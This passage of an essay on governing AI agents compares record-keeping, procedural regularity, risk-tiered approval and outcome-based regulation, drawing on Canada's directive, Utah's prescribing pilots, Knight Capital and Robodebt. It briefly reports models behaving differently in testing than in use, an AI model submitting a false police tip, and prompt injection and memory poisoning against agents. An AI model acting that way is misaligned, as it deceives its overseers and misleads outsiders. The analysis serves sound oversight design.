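These arrangements developed separately, in response to each industry's problems. Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh offer a more general justification in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021). They start from administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. An English court reviewing such a decision asks whether the official had the power to make it, followed a fair procedure, took the relevant facts into account and ignored irrelevant ones. It does not normally ask whether it would have decided the same way. The court reviews the decision after it is made, using evidence of how the official reached it.

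Cobbe and her co-authors argue that organisations can open automated decisions to similar scrutiny if they keep suitable records of the whole process. They divide it into four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions and investigating them afterwards. The insurer's commissioning records would show why it bought the agent and what risks it considered, and the model-building records would cover data and tests. For each claim, the insurer would record what the agent received and consulted, what any employee did and what the customer was told. At the investigation stage, it would record complaints, audits and what it changed in response.

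This approach can reveal decisions that an explanation of the model alone would leave out. Suppose the insurer's managers told the developers to raise the refusal rate to 15%. An accurate account of how the model weighed one customer's photographs would not reveal that instruction, but a record of the commissioning stage might. Cobbe and her co-authors want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them, which does not mean logging everything. A regulator needs different material from a customer.

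Their argument allows for prior approval. If a person approves decisions, that person's work becomes part of the process, and an outsider should be able to review it too. But English courts can quash a decision, and a record has little effect unless someone who reads it can do the same.

### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues propose a narrower and more exact goal called procedural regularity. An organisation achieves it by fixing its rule before it sees the cases and then applying that same rule to everyone. Publishing the source code does not prove that it has done so, because an outsider cannot tell whether the published code is the code that ran. Publication may also expose trade secrets or help people cheat.

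Kroll and colleagues propose a cryptographic solution. Before the first claim arrives, the insurer publishes a commitment to its decision rule. A commitment is a string of characters, computed from a file, that reveals nothing about the file's contents but prevents the insurer from later passing off a different file as the original. For each claim, the insurer also commits to the data it used and attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the information behind it. This proof shows that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, produces the outcome the customer received. Customers can check the proof without seeing the insurer's fraud tests, and a court could order the insurer to disclose the committed files, then examine the rule itself.

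A human approver can't prove that they applied the same standard to every case. A claims manager may be strict on Monday and generous on Friday without noticing the change. A tested and documented process can therefore, in principle, give stronger assurance of equal treatment than human approval can.

The proof does not show that the rule is good. Michigan's MIDAS system could presumably have passed such a test despite its false fraud findings, as long as it applied the same flawed rule to everyone.

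Procedural regularity is also harder to define for an agent, because the "rule" would have to include the language model, its instructions, its tools and the random numbers that influence its output. In Kroll and colleagues' method for handling randomness, the organisation commits in advance to the source of its random numbers, so it cannot draw again until it likes the result. The insurer could then prove that it had not tampered with anything, but two customers with identical claims might still receive different answers, which few people would call applying the same rule to both. If the agent also consults a live website or a model on a supplier's servers, the insurer can record the responses but cannot commit beforehand to a system it does not control.

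### The Bank of England in 2026

The Bank of England has come closer to the process view than most financial authorities but has not adopted it as policy. Sarah Breeden (2026), its deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change*, a speech at a central banking conference in Sintra, that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". She added that the existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind and that more sophisticated frameworks for governance and accountability might be needed.

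The remark includes the word "all", so a regulator could agree with it and still require approval for large or irreversible payments. Breeden's suggestions for markets do resemble the rules for algorithmic trading. She asked whether agents might need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a collapse. She also pointed out that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and that shoppers have mainly used agents for recommendations. Finance therefore has little experience yet with agents that act alone where mistakes are expensive.

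Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, also put more weight on firms keeping overall accountability.

Firms had told the Bank of England much the same thing in late 2025, at three roundtables with smaller and UK-focused banks, global banks, and insurers. According to the Bank's summary, several participants said that their usual approach to validation would stop working as agents spread, because it depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. The rise of agents also challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several participants wanted risk management to emphasise testing, monitoring and guardrails around the whole system's outcomes more.

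These firms would save money if regulators agreed with them, and the summary doesn't name anyone or present data. But their first point, that existing validation would have to change to cover agents, is inconvenient for them. Many of their risk departments were also cautious enough about AI to slow its introduction, and participants disagreed about whether that caution was excessive.

The Bank of England also runs a consortium of members from banks, technology companies and universities, jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. Its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion of whether AI-driven markets pose any risks that algorithmic trading does not. Some members doubted that they do. Others pointed to the partly random behaviour of AI and to effects of scale. One member thought errors might become so numerous and varied that firms would have to monitor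 a system's individual components in real time, not only its outputs.

British firms can work from the UK's supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23. Several roundtable participants praised it as a pragmatic basis for adopting AI, and the consortium's members have discussed how it applies to generative models and their prompts. American banks have no equivalent discussion under SR 26-2 because that guidance excludes generative models.

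### Whether an agent resembles a steriliser

The precedents cover processes that do a narrow job, stay the same between tests and produce measurable results. An agent meets these conditions only partly, and how fully it does so depends heavily on how the firm sets it up.

The insurer can limit its agent to a few actions, for example paying up to a set amount, refusing, or asking for a document, so that testers can examine each one. The insurer cannot limit the inputs in the same way. A device maker chooses what goes into its steriliser, but the insurer's customers send photographs, long emails and receipts in any language, and a dishonest customer may include text designed to manipulate the agent. People also try to mislead trading algorithms, but they have to do it through orders with a price and a quantity, which give them less room than an email does.

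Supporters reply that the firm doesn't need to foresee every email if it has made the worst outcomes impossible. This approach works well for payments, which software can cap. It works less well for refusals, because the insurer can remove the agent's power to refuse only by sending every doubtful claim to a person, though it may well decide to do that.

The insurer also has some control over the system's stability. It can fix the model version, the instructions and the tools, and apply change control to all of them. This is harder if it rents the model. Members of the Bank's consortium noted that firms may have limited control over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice. A device maker would not accept a steriliser whose supplier could change the temperature overnight. An insurer can likewise demand a contract that restricts changes to the model, though a small insurer may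 not get one.

Even a frozen agent may vary between runs, as a later section discusses. A process that varies can still be validated if the variation stays within the range that the tests covered, as with temperatures in a steriliser. But engineers know far more about how heat spreads through a steriliser's chamber than anyone knows about how an agent's answers vary across possible claims.

Breeden mentions evidence of a more serious difficulty, which is that some models behave differently in testing than in real use. Validation assumes that performance in the test predicts performance afterwards. That is a reasonable assumption for a steriliser, because steam kills spores in the same way whether or not an engineer is watching. The best answer is probably to test the agent on real work. For some weeks, the insurer could have it process live claims while employees made the actual decisions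 without seeing its answers. Comparing the two sets of decisions would reveal many errors, and the agent would have few clues that it was being tested. The insurer would have to keep its claims staff until the trial was over.

Some types of decision are easier to measure than others. The amount an agent paid is easy to check, but it is harder to tell whether it should have paid, partly because customers who accept a wrongful refusal don't complain. Banks have the same problem with their lending models, since they don't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. Regulators have tolerated this for years. Outcomes in banking are therefore measured less fully than supporters of the precedent sometimes suggest, and agents would need less measurement to meet the same standard.

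The insurer is better placed than the bank here because its reviewers can reopen a random sample of refusals and decide each claim again. This gives a fair estimate of the error rate as long as the reviewers can agree on the right answer. They will probably agree about a cracked screen, but they may not about a customer who reported her spoiled food late because she was in hospital. If they can't agree, the insurer has no error rate to monitor. The process view is therefore much more persuasive for decisions that a competent second person could mark right or wrong.

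Stopping an agent may also be harder than stopping a trading algorithm. A trading firm that cancels its orders can usually sit out the rest of the day. Members of the consortium worried that using a kill switch on a faulty system might also block payments across the financial system. If the insurer halts its agent, 10,000 claims a day pile up, and the 42 people who might have handled them no longer work there. A firm can credibly stop its agent only if it has another way to do the work, and keeping that alternative ready uses up part of the saving.

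Supporters also point out, fairly, that human employees would fail most of these tests. Nobody validates a new claims handler on several thousand past cases, and people are less consistent late in the week. But 42 employees tend to make different mistakes, while one agent can make the same mistake in every claim it handles. A faulty update could affect thousands of customers before reviewers caught it in the daily sample. RTS 6 limits this risk by requiring trading firms to launch new algorithms under tight limits. The insurer could similarly give each new version a few hundred claims a day until reviewers have checked the results.

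## The case for scaling approval to risk and track record

Supporters of the third view would require human approval where a mistake would be serious or permanent, and let an agent act alone where a mistake would be minor and easy to undo. They would require fewer approvals as evidence accumulates that the agent is reliable, much as trading firms can loosen the limits on a new algorithm once it has performed well.

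Their main argument is that reviewers have limited attention. If the insurer's 42 reviewers must approve every claim, each claim gets two minutes, whether it concerns $60 of spoiled food or a customer the agent is about to report for fraud. If the agent settled the 9,500 simplest claims without approval, the same reviewers could spend 40 minutes on each of the other 500, long enough to call the customer who reported her loss late and learn that she had been in hospital.

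Employers already scale approval to risk and track record. An insurer might let a new claims handler settle claims of up to $500 without approval, raise the limit after a good year, and still require a second signature when its most experienced employee settles a million-dollar claim. The principle also has some official support in data protection. A checklist from the EDPS (2026), which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, calls for oversight in proportion to risk and allows lighter approaches for lower-risk uses.

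### What one approval is worth

The expected loss that an approval avoids is p × d × L, where p is the chance that the action is bad, d is the chance that the approver catches it, and L is the loss if nobody catches it. Suppose an agent pays invoices of $50,000 and one in a thousand is fraudulent, so p is 0.1%. An approver who catches 80% of the fraudulent invoices saves an average of $40 per approval. At a measured catch rate of 13.6% (discussed in a later section), the saving is $6.80.

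If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a two-minute check costs $2 and is worth making even at the lower catch rate. A ten-minute check costs $10 and is worth making only if the reviewer catches at least a fifth of the bad invoices. Approval is harder to justify for the insurer's small claims. With p at 1%, d at 0.8 and L at $60, an approval costs $2 and saves an average of 48 cents.

That last result depends on whose losses count. An insurer that counted only its own money would put the loss from a wrongful refusal at zero, while the customer may lose more than $60 if, say, she needed the money for food that week. The formula is useful for comparing approvals, but a firm can get almost any answer from it by choosing a convenient value for L.

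A good track record lowers p. If experience shows that only one invoice in 10,000 is fraudulent, the careful approver saves $4 per approval instead of $40, and the firm may reasonably stop requiring approval. For a payment of $5 million, the same approver would still save $400. The firm should therefore drop approval for ordinary payments long before it does so for very large ones. It may also make too few very large payments to learn how often the agent gets them wrong.

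Later review can avoid only the part of the loss that is still reversible. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of fraudulent payments the next morning, when the bank can recover 60% of the money. Review is then worth $24 per payment, less than careful approval but more than careless approval. If the review happens a month later, when the bank can recover only 5%, it is worth $2. (The recovery rates are invented.) If an action can't be undone, later review saves nothing on it but may prevent the next one, a benefit the formula omits.

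The formula also assumes that p is stable. A faulty update could raise it from 0.1% to 50% overnight, and the firm would keep skipping approvals based on the old figure until someone noticed.

### Canada's four impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts the systems that federal departments use for decisions about the public into four levels based on risk. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and their effects are often brief and reversible. Level II decisions have moderate impacts that are likely reversible. Level III decisions have high impacts that can be difficult to reverse, and Level IV decisions have very high impacts that are often irreversible.

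In the directive's 2023 text, a system at Level I or II may make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, the department must build in specific points for human intervention, and a human must make the final decision. The deputy head, usually the department's most senior civil servant, must approve running a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve running a Level IV system.

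Canada amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen senior accountability and monitoring, according to the government's *Progress on AI in government*. A November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive*, kept the division between the lower and upper levels and proposed that departments record how often people override a system and use the findings to correct it. Such a record would help show whether the human at Level III changes anything.

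A department finds its system's level by completing a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The current version has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, about the project, the system, the algorithm, the type of decision, its impact and the data. A score of up to 25% means Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. Another 41 questions ask what the department has done to manage the risks. If the department earns at least 80% of the points available for these, the tool takes 15% off the risk score.

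That deduction can remove the human decision-maker. A system with 95 risk points scores 56%, which puts it in Level III, but the deduction lowers its score to about 48%, which is Level II, where the system may decide alone. The deduction is defensible because good safeguards reduce risk, but the safeguards in the questionnaire include consultations and privacy measures, which do not catch a wrong decision the way a careful official might.

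Adding up points could also place a system with grave, irreversible effects in Level II. The questions about the decision and its impact, including whether anyone can reverse it, are worth at most 60 points combined. A system with the maximum score on both and no points elsewhere would reach about 36%, well inside that level. In practice, such a system would almost certainly collect points for its data and design too. Still, a rule that any irreversible decision needs a human would follow the logic of the third view more closely than a total in which irreversibility is one item among 65.

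The Canadian scheme rates a whole system, which makes it easy to administer but poorly suited to an agent. The insurer's agent can request a receipt, pay $60 or accuse somebody of fraud, and a single level for all three would be too strict for some or too lenient for others.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has made track record part of its scheme. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in which its AI issues first prescriptions for acne to adults in the state. Users submit photographs of their face and a medical history. According to Sunil's *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026), the app calculates a severity score and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor.

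ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. The AI then issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews its decisions daily, after the fact. After the 500th, physicians review only a weekly sample. (Accounts differ on whether the counts refer to patients or prescriptions.)

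Nolla's AI can choose only from topical treatments that the program has approved in advance. If it chooses the wrong cream, a physician who finds the mistake the next day can usually have the patient stop using it, so later review has a good chance of limiting the harm. Later review would help much less with a drug that can injure someone with the first dose.

The company says that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, physicians would disagree with up to four of the first 100 prescriptions. Not all of these would be errors, since dermatologists also disagree with each other, but the figure does not distinguish a preference for another cream from a dangerous choice. A staged scheme should specify in advance which errors, and how many, would stop the AI from advancing. The news accounts give the number of cases for each stage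 but no such limit. Even if the first 100 cases contained no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 3% because the sample is small, a problem discussed in a later section.

The legal terms give Nolla some reason to be careful. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow the safety protocol it proposed, and all parties must sign any change to that protocol. Nolla's terms of service may not limit its liability for physical harm caused by the AI's output. The state grants relief from some of its own rules but does not endorse the product. It cannot waive federal law, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the system may be a medical device that needs FDA review.

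An earlier Utah pilot, with the company Doctronic, has renewed prescriptions since January 2026. The Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, instead describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by a random sample of about 10%. Counting by drug class is the better design, because success in renewing blood pressure tablets is weak evidence of success with diabetes drugs.

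Doctronic has to complete more cases than Nolla before physicians stop checking each one, even though Doctronic renews prescriptions and Nolla writes first ones, which takes more judgment. The most likely justification is that a mistake with a diabetes drug can do far more damage than a mistake with an acne cream. If so, the pilots follow the third view fairly closely, since the number of cases physicians must check depends on how severe the harm could be.

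Other laws, such as Article 22 of the GDPR and California's rule on medical necessity, apply regardless of how accurate the software has been. Even in Utah, a good record should not count indefinitely. If Nolla replaced the model behind its app after the 500th case, a cautious regulator would return the AI to the previous stage.

### Sorting actions instead of systems

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* applies the same reasoning to single actions. It advises firms to consider how much damage an agent could do and how likely that damage is. The potential damage depends partly on how sensitive the agent's data is and whether its actions can be reversed. A more autonomous agent with a more complex task is more likely to go wrong.

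IMDA then suggests when a person should have to approve an agent's action. Its examples include high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in health care, and irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment. It also includes unusual behaviour, such as a delivery agent picking a route twice as long as normal. Users may also set their own thresholds, such as approving any purchase above a certain price. Checking for unusual behaviour is valuable because it doesn't require the firm to list dangerous actions beforehand, but somebody still has to define "normal".

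Taken literally, the payments example would return most of the insurer's claims to human review. A firm would also have to account for the amount at stake, as the formula does, and IMDA leaves that judgment to the firm.

Singapore also hosted a scientific meeting in May 2026 that produced ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list human oversight, auditability and the ability to interrupt an agent among them, and say the evidence is much more mature for some principles than for others.

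*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed design, with three tiers for agents that help banks respond to security threats. In Tier 1, the agent works alone on reversible tasks such as looking up a suspicious web address or summarising an alert. Tier 2 covers medium-impact actions and reversible steps to contain a threat, which an analyst must countersign. Tier 3 covers actions that are severe, hard to reverse, binding on the bank's dealings with regulators, or likely to affect customers. A named person must explicitly approve these and record the reason.

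The agent chooses the tier based on the type of action, the severity of the problem, its own confidence and whether the action is reversible. It logs its choice and reasons. In one example, an email that appears to come from a client asks the bank to transfer €184,000. The agent suspects an impostor, rates the severity as medium and its confidence as 0.71, and recommends holding the payment and drafting a notice to the regulator. Both steps are reversible, so the case goes to Tier 2 and waits for an analyst.

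The example also shows how much depends on the labels. If the email is genuine, holding the payment affects a customer, which would arguably make it a Tier 3 action. Fatouros and colleagues have not yet tested the design, but their plan requires the routing to score at least 0.9 out of 1 on a measure of agreement with human labels, averaged across the tiers. That measure treats letting an irreversible action through unapproved as no worse than sending a harmless lookup to an analyst, although the first mistake could cost the bank far more.

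### A randomised trial of allocating attention

The best evidence that software can direct human attention well comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to one supported by AI. In the AI group, the software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas.

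*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the full results. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower in the AI group, according to a January 2026 report by the medical news service ecancer.

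This is strong evidence for the general claim that people can find more while checking less. The trial was large and randomized, and it counted cancers that surfaced after a clear screening, so the results did not rest only on the radiologists' own judgments. However, the software both marked the images and allocated the second readings, and the trial cannot separate the two effects. Some or all of the extra cancers may have been found because of the marks.

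The trial is much weaker evidence about AI agents. The software took no action and scored only one kind of image for one disease. An agent's risk score would have to cover emails, payments and file deletions, and many of its errors would never surface the way a missed cancer does. More importantly, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial tested whether a second reader could be reserved for the riskiest cases. An insurer that copied it would have one person read all 10,000 claims and a second person read the riskiest thousand or so. The trial gives no direct support for leaving 9,500 claims unread.

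### When the damage outruns the review

Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to a 2013 Securities and Exchange Commission order against the firm, a technician had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, and no second person checked the work. On that server, incoming orders set off an old function that kept buying and selling because it did not track whether earlier orders had gone through. Knight's staff then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the other seven servers. By the time they stopped the system, it had made over four million trades.

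The loss came to about $10 million a minute. A review at the end of the day would have come too late to prevent it, and no firm could have had people approve four million orders. But a second person could have checked the installation in a few minutes, before the market opened. The software update deserved prior approval because it was rare and affected every order that followed. A tiered scheme can handle this well if its designers rank a routine update as high-risk, which they might easily fail to do. Fatouros and colleagues put upgrades that require new permissions in their highest tier.

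Detection was the problem when Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. If detectives had acted on it, withdrawing it two months later would not have undone an interrogation or an arrest.

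Under IMDA's standard, a person should approve a web form before an agent submits it, because the form is a message to an outsider and therefore irreversible. A firm might well let an agent submit forms freely, since this looks like a Tier 1 action. According to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a blunter remedy that makes approval of such forms unnecessary.

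The risk rating should therefore account for how quickly a mistake would be detected, as well as whether it can be reversed. The insurer can correct a wrongful refusal at any time by sending $60, but the refusal will stand if the customer never complains and no reviewer opens the file. Before a firm classifies an action as reversible and leaves it to the agent, it should be able to say who would notice a mistake and how soon.

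### Who sets the tiers

The people who benefit from automation often decide how risky it is. Canadian departments score their own systems, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that knows little about its system may therefore receive a lower score than one that has studied its system's faults. Requiring the highest-scoring option instead would be safer and would give departments a reason to find the missing answers.

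As a check on scoring, Canadian departments must publish their assessments, and the Government of Canada (2025) requires experts to review any system at Level II or above. But a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I avoids the review that might have caught the error.

In Utah, the company proposes the safety protocol, and officials have to agree to it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cannot approve a pilot alone; according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the industry must also sign. The Doctronic pilot still drew a complaint in April 2026 from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which said it had learned of the agreement late and called for the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that officials judged the platform to be operating safely and pointed out that physicians were still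 overseeing it.

That answer was fair for the stage the pilot had reached, but it did not settle who should decide when the physicians can stop. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) promised to involve the board more in vetting future pilots, and Nolla worked with the board before launching in October.

Letting the agent set the tier is riskier still. If it mistakes a severe problem for a minor one, the action also skips the human review that might have caught the mistake. An agent that misreads a forged email as genuine will probably rate the resulting payment as routine. Ordinary software can reduce this danger by enforcing fixed rules, such as sending every payment above $5,000 or to a new account to a person, however the agent rates it. The agent could then raise an action's tier but never lower it.

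Supporters can also answer that someone has to decide how much scrutiny actions get under any scheme. Under universal approval, a manager still decides how many minutes a reviewer gets, and few people outside the firm see that decision. Outsiders could at least challenge written tiers by examining a random sample of the actions that no person approved and counting how many belonged in a higher tier.

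### Small steps with a large result

A scheme that rates each action separately can miss the combined risk of many small ones. If the insurer's agent may pay claims under $200 without approval, a fraudster could submit 200 claims of $150 under different names and collect $30,000, although a single payment of that size would have gone to a manager. Most of Knight's four million trades would likewise have looked ordinary individually.

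Different kinds of steps can also cause harm in combination. Reading a customer's file, writing a summary and sending an email are each routine, but an agent that does all three after receiving a cleverly worded message could send one customer's medical details to another.

Cumulative limits deal with much of the first problem. Terminal 3's payroll credential already includes one, and the insurer could cap payments per bank account, per address and per hour. For the second problem, a firm can restrict combinations of actions. For example, an agent that has opened a medical record could need a person's approval before emailing anyone outside the company. Fatouros and colleagues apply a related rule to memory, requiring an analyst to review anything the agent stores that will affect its later reasoning. Otherwise, an attacker could plant false information through a series of harmless-looking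 updates.

These rules catch only combinations that someone has thought of, and a capable agent may reach the same result by another route. Several agents can also stay within their individual limits while together exceeding any sensible total. Canada's method of rating whole systems is less exposed to this problem because it starts from the final decision, but it loses the main benefit of tiers, which is sparing reviewers the easy cases.

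Cumulative limits also work only for things that can be counted, such as dollars, emails or deleted files. They would miss a slight tendency to refuse claims from people who write in poor English, because no single refusal looks wrong and no total reaches a cap. Finding that tendency would take a later review of thousands of decisions, so even a well-designed set of tiers depends on good records.

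## The case that neither approval nor documentation is enough

An organisation can have a person sign every decision, keep a complete record of each one, and still harm people on a large scale. The people signing may have no time to review the decisions or no power to refuse them, and the records may accurately describe a process that was unlawful from the start. Supporters of the fourth view therefore want the law to focus less on how an organisation supervises a system and more on whether it may use the system at all and on the results. They would prohibit some uses, require proof of benefit before others begin, and make organisations pay for the harm they cause.

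Suppose the insurer keeps its 42 approvers, logs everything, and wrongly refuses 50 claims a day. An inspector who checks only for signatures and logs will find nothing wrong. Under the fourth view, the insurer would have had to show before launch that its agent treats customers at least as well as the claims staff did. The insurer would also owe something for every wrongful refusal, whether or not a person approved it.

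### Green's objection to human oversight

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring an official to oversee it. Ben Green (2021), who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that do this. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others let software advise an official who is free to ignore its advice. The most demanding require the official's involvement to be meaningful.

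Green argues that people cannot do what these policies require. An official is supposed to notice when a risk score is wrong, usually without knowing how the software produced it. (The next section covers the experiments on this.) Overseers are also short of time. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he says the people who oversee automated bans of Gmail accounts "have many cases to review".

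Green also argues that policies requiring human oversight make it easier to adopt bad software. A legislator who hears that an official will check every result may stop asking whether the software is accurate enough to use. When something goes wrong, the vendor can say it only sold advice, and the agency can blame the official who followed it. If Green is right, ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because the agency might never have got permission to use the software without the promise of oversight.

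The Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *State v. Loomis* fits this description well. Eric Loomis objected that the judge who sentenced him had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending by a method its maker kept secret. The court allowed judges to keep using such scores as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It also required each score to come with a written warning stating, among other things, that nobody had completed a study validating the program on Wisconsin's population. The court could have required that study but instead relied on judges to make allowances for its absence.

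Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for a given decision, and some uses would be prohibited. If its plan relied on caseworkers to correct the software, it would need evidence that they actually do. It could, for example, give them files containing known errors and count how many they catch. The agency would then have to publish its justification and win democratic approval before adopting the system.

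A major strength of this proposal is that it moves the burden of proof away from critics, who now usually have to show that oversight fails, often after years of use and without access to the files. The drawback is that useful systems would arrive later, and the officials they replace might do no better on the same test. A sensible version would compare the software with the existing service, since a slow and error-prone office also harms people.

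Green writes about governments, and an insurer has no electorate to consult. The closest equivalent for a private firm would be a licence from a regulator. American drug makers, for example, cannot sell a new medicine until the FDA accepts evidence that it is safe and effective. The EU's AI Act has also banned a few uses since February 2025, including certain kinds of social scoring. But a licence depends on tests and documents, so this part of the fourth view is closer to the process view than its supporters may like. The main difference is that an outsider judges the evidence and can refuse the licence.

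### Edelman and symbolic compliance

Outsiders can also be too easily satisfied. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without specifying how employers had to comply. Employers created equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. In a 1992 article, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, Edelman argued that these displayed attention to the law whether or not they changed how managers treated people.

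Judges then began to treat the structures as evidence of compliance. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and four colleagues studied a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999. They looked for deference, meaning that a judge inferred fair treatment from the presence of a policy or procedure without asking whether it worked. Deference became more common over the period, and was most likely when the employee had little clout and when the judge had to assess the organisation without direct evidence of what happened inside it. Edelman called the process legal endogeneity, because the organisations a law regulates end up shaping what the law means.

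The law on AI oversight leaves similar gaps because it uses words such as "meaningful" and "appropriate" that someone has to interpret. The insurer could fill these gaps with an AI ethics committee, a logging product and a 90-page validation report. An examiner can confirm in an afternoon that all three exist, but deciding 200 refused claims again, at ten minutes each, would take most of a week. New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring software, covered in a later section, raises the same worry about what an audit proves.

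Edelman's findings are consistent with some of these structures working, so a judge who infers fair treatment from a good grievance procedure may be right. Some structures also seem to work much better than others. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to raise the share of women and Black employees in management. Gains were broader after employers made specific staff responsible for the result. The lesson for AI is to find out which structures change outcomes, and regulators can do that only if they measure outcomes.

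### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a data-matching program, which became known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The program used fixed rules and no AI. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains that the program took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

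Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses the job, and receives benefits for the second half. Averaging assigns the person A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. The person truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits, so the program counts A$1,000 as undeclared income in each of those 13 fortnights. The method works for people with a steady salary, but many people who need benefits have casual or intermittent work.

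People who could not explain the discrepancy received a debt, which the government could recover from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. The government eventually admitted that debts based on averaging alone had no proper legal basis. It had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

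Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, thought the main message of the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme was that there should have been a human in the loop. This is partly right, because prior approval would have limited the damage, if only by slowing the program down. Before automation, staff made only about 20,000 of these interventions a year, according to the law firm Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Government to Pay $1.8 Billion Over Illegal Robodebt Extortion Scheme*. At that rate, they would have needed more than 20 years to reach 433,000 people.

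Human approval of each debt would not have made the debts in Australia's Robodebt scheme lawful. The scheme began with a manual phase in 2015, and later versions involved staff more, as BTW Media points out. An official told to average a person's income would have done so. To prevent the false debts, the official would have needed the person's payslips and the authority to drop the case.

People at a much higher level did approve the scheme. According to the Royal Commission's account, which Beach quotes, lawyers in the social services department warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document stating that the law would have to change, and he agreed that officials should work on the change. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging,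 and Cabinet approved it.

Better records would not have stopped Robodebt either, because the warnings were already in writing. By the end of 2016 the scheme had also drawn heavy public criticism, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for debts, but it did not normally publish rulings at that level, and the department carried on without challenging them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that oversight agencies held several inquiries, none of which ended the scheme. No one with the power to end it both understood the problem and was willing to act.

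Routine quality checks might have missed the problem too. A reviewer who compared a sample of debts with the department's policy would have marked them correct, since the policy was to average.

Robodebt is also a warning about Green's alternative. Elected ministers approved the scheme based on a proposal that misdescribed it. Public review would have helped only if the public had seen the actual rule. The Royal Commission wanted business rules and algorithms open to independent expert scrutiny, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. An accountant or a welfare lawyer could have found the flaw in the averaging rule within minutes.

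### Michigan's MIDAS

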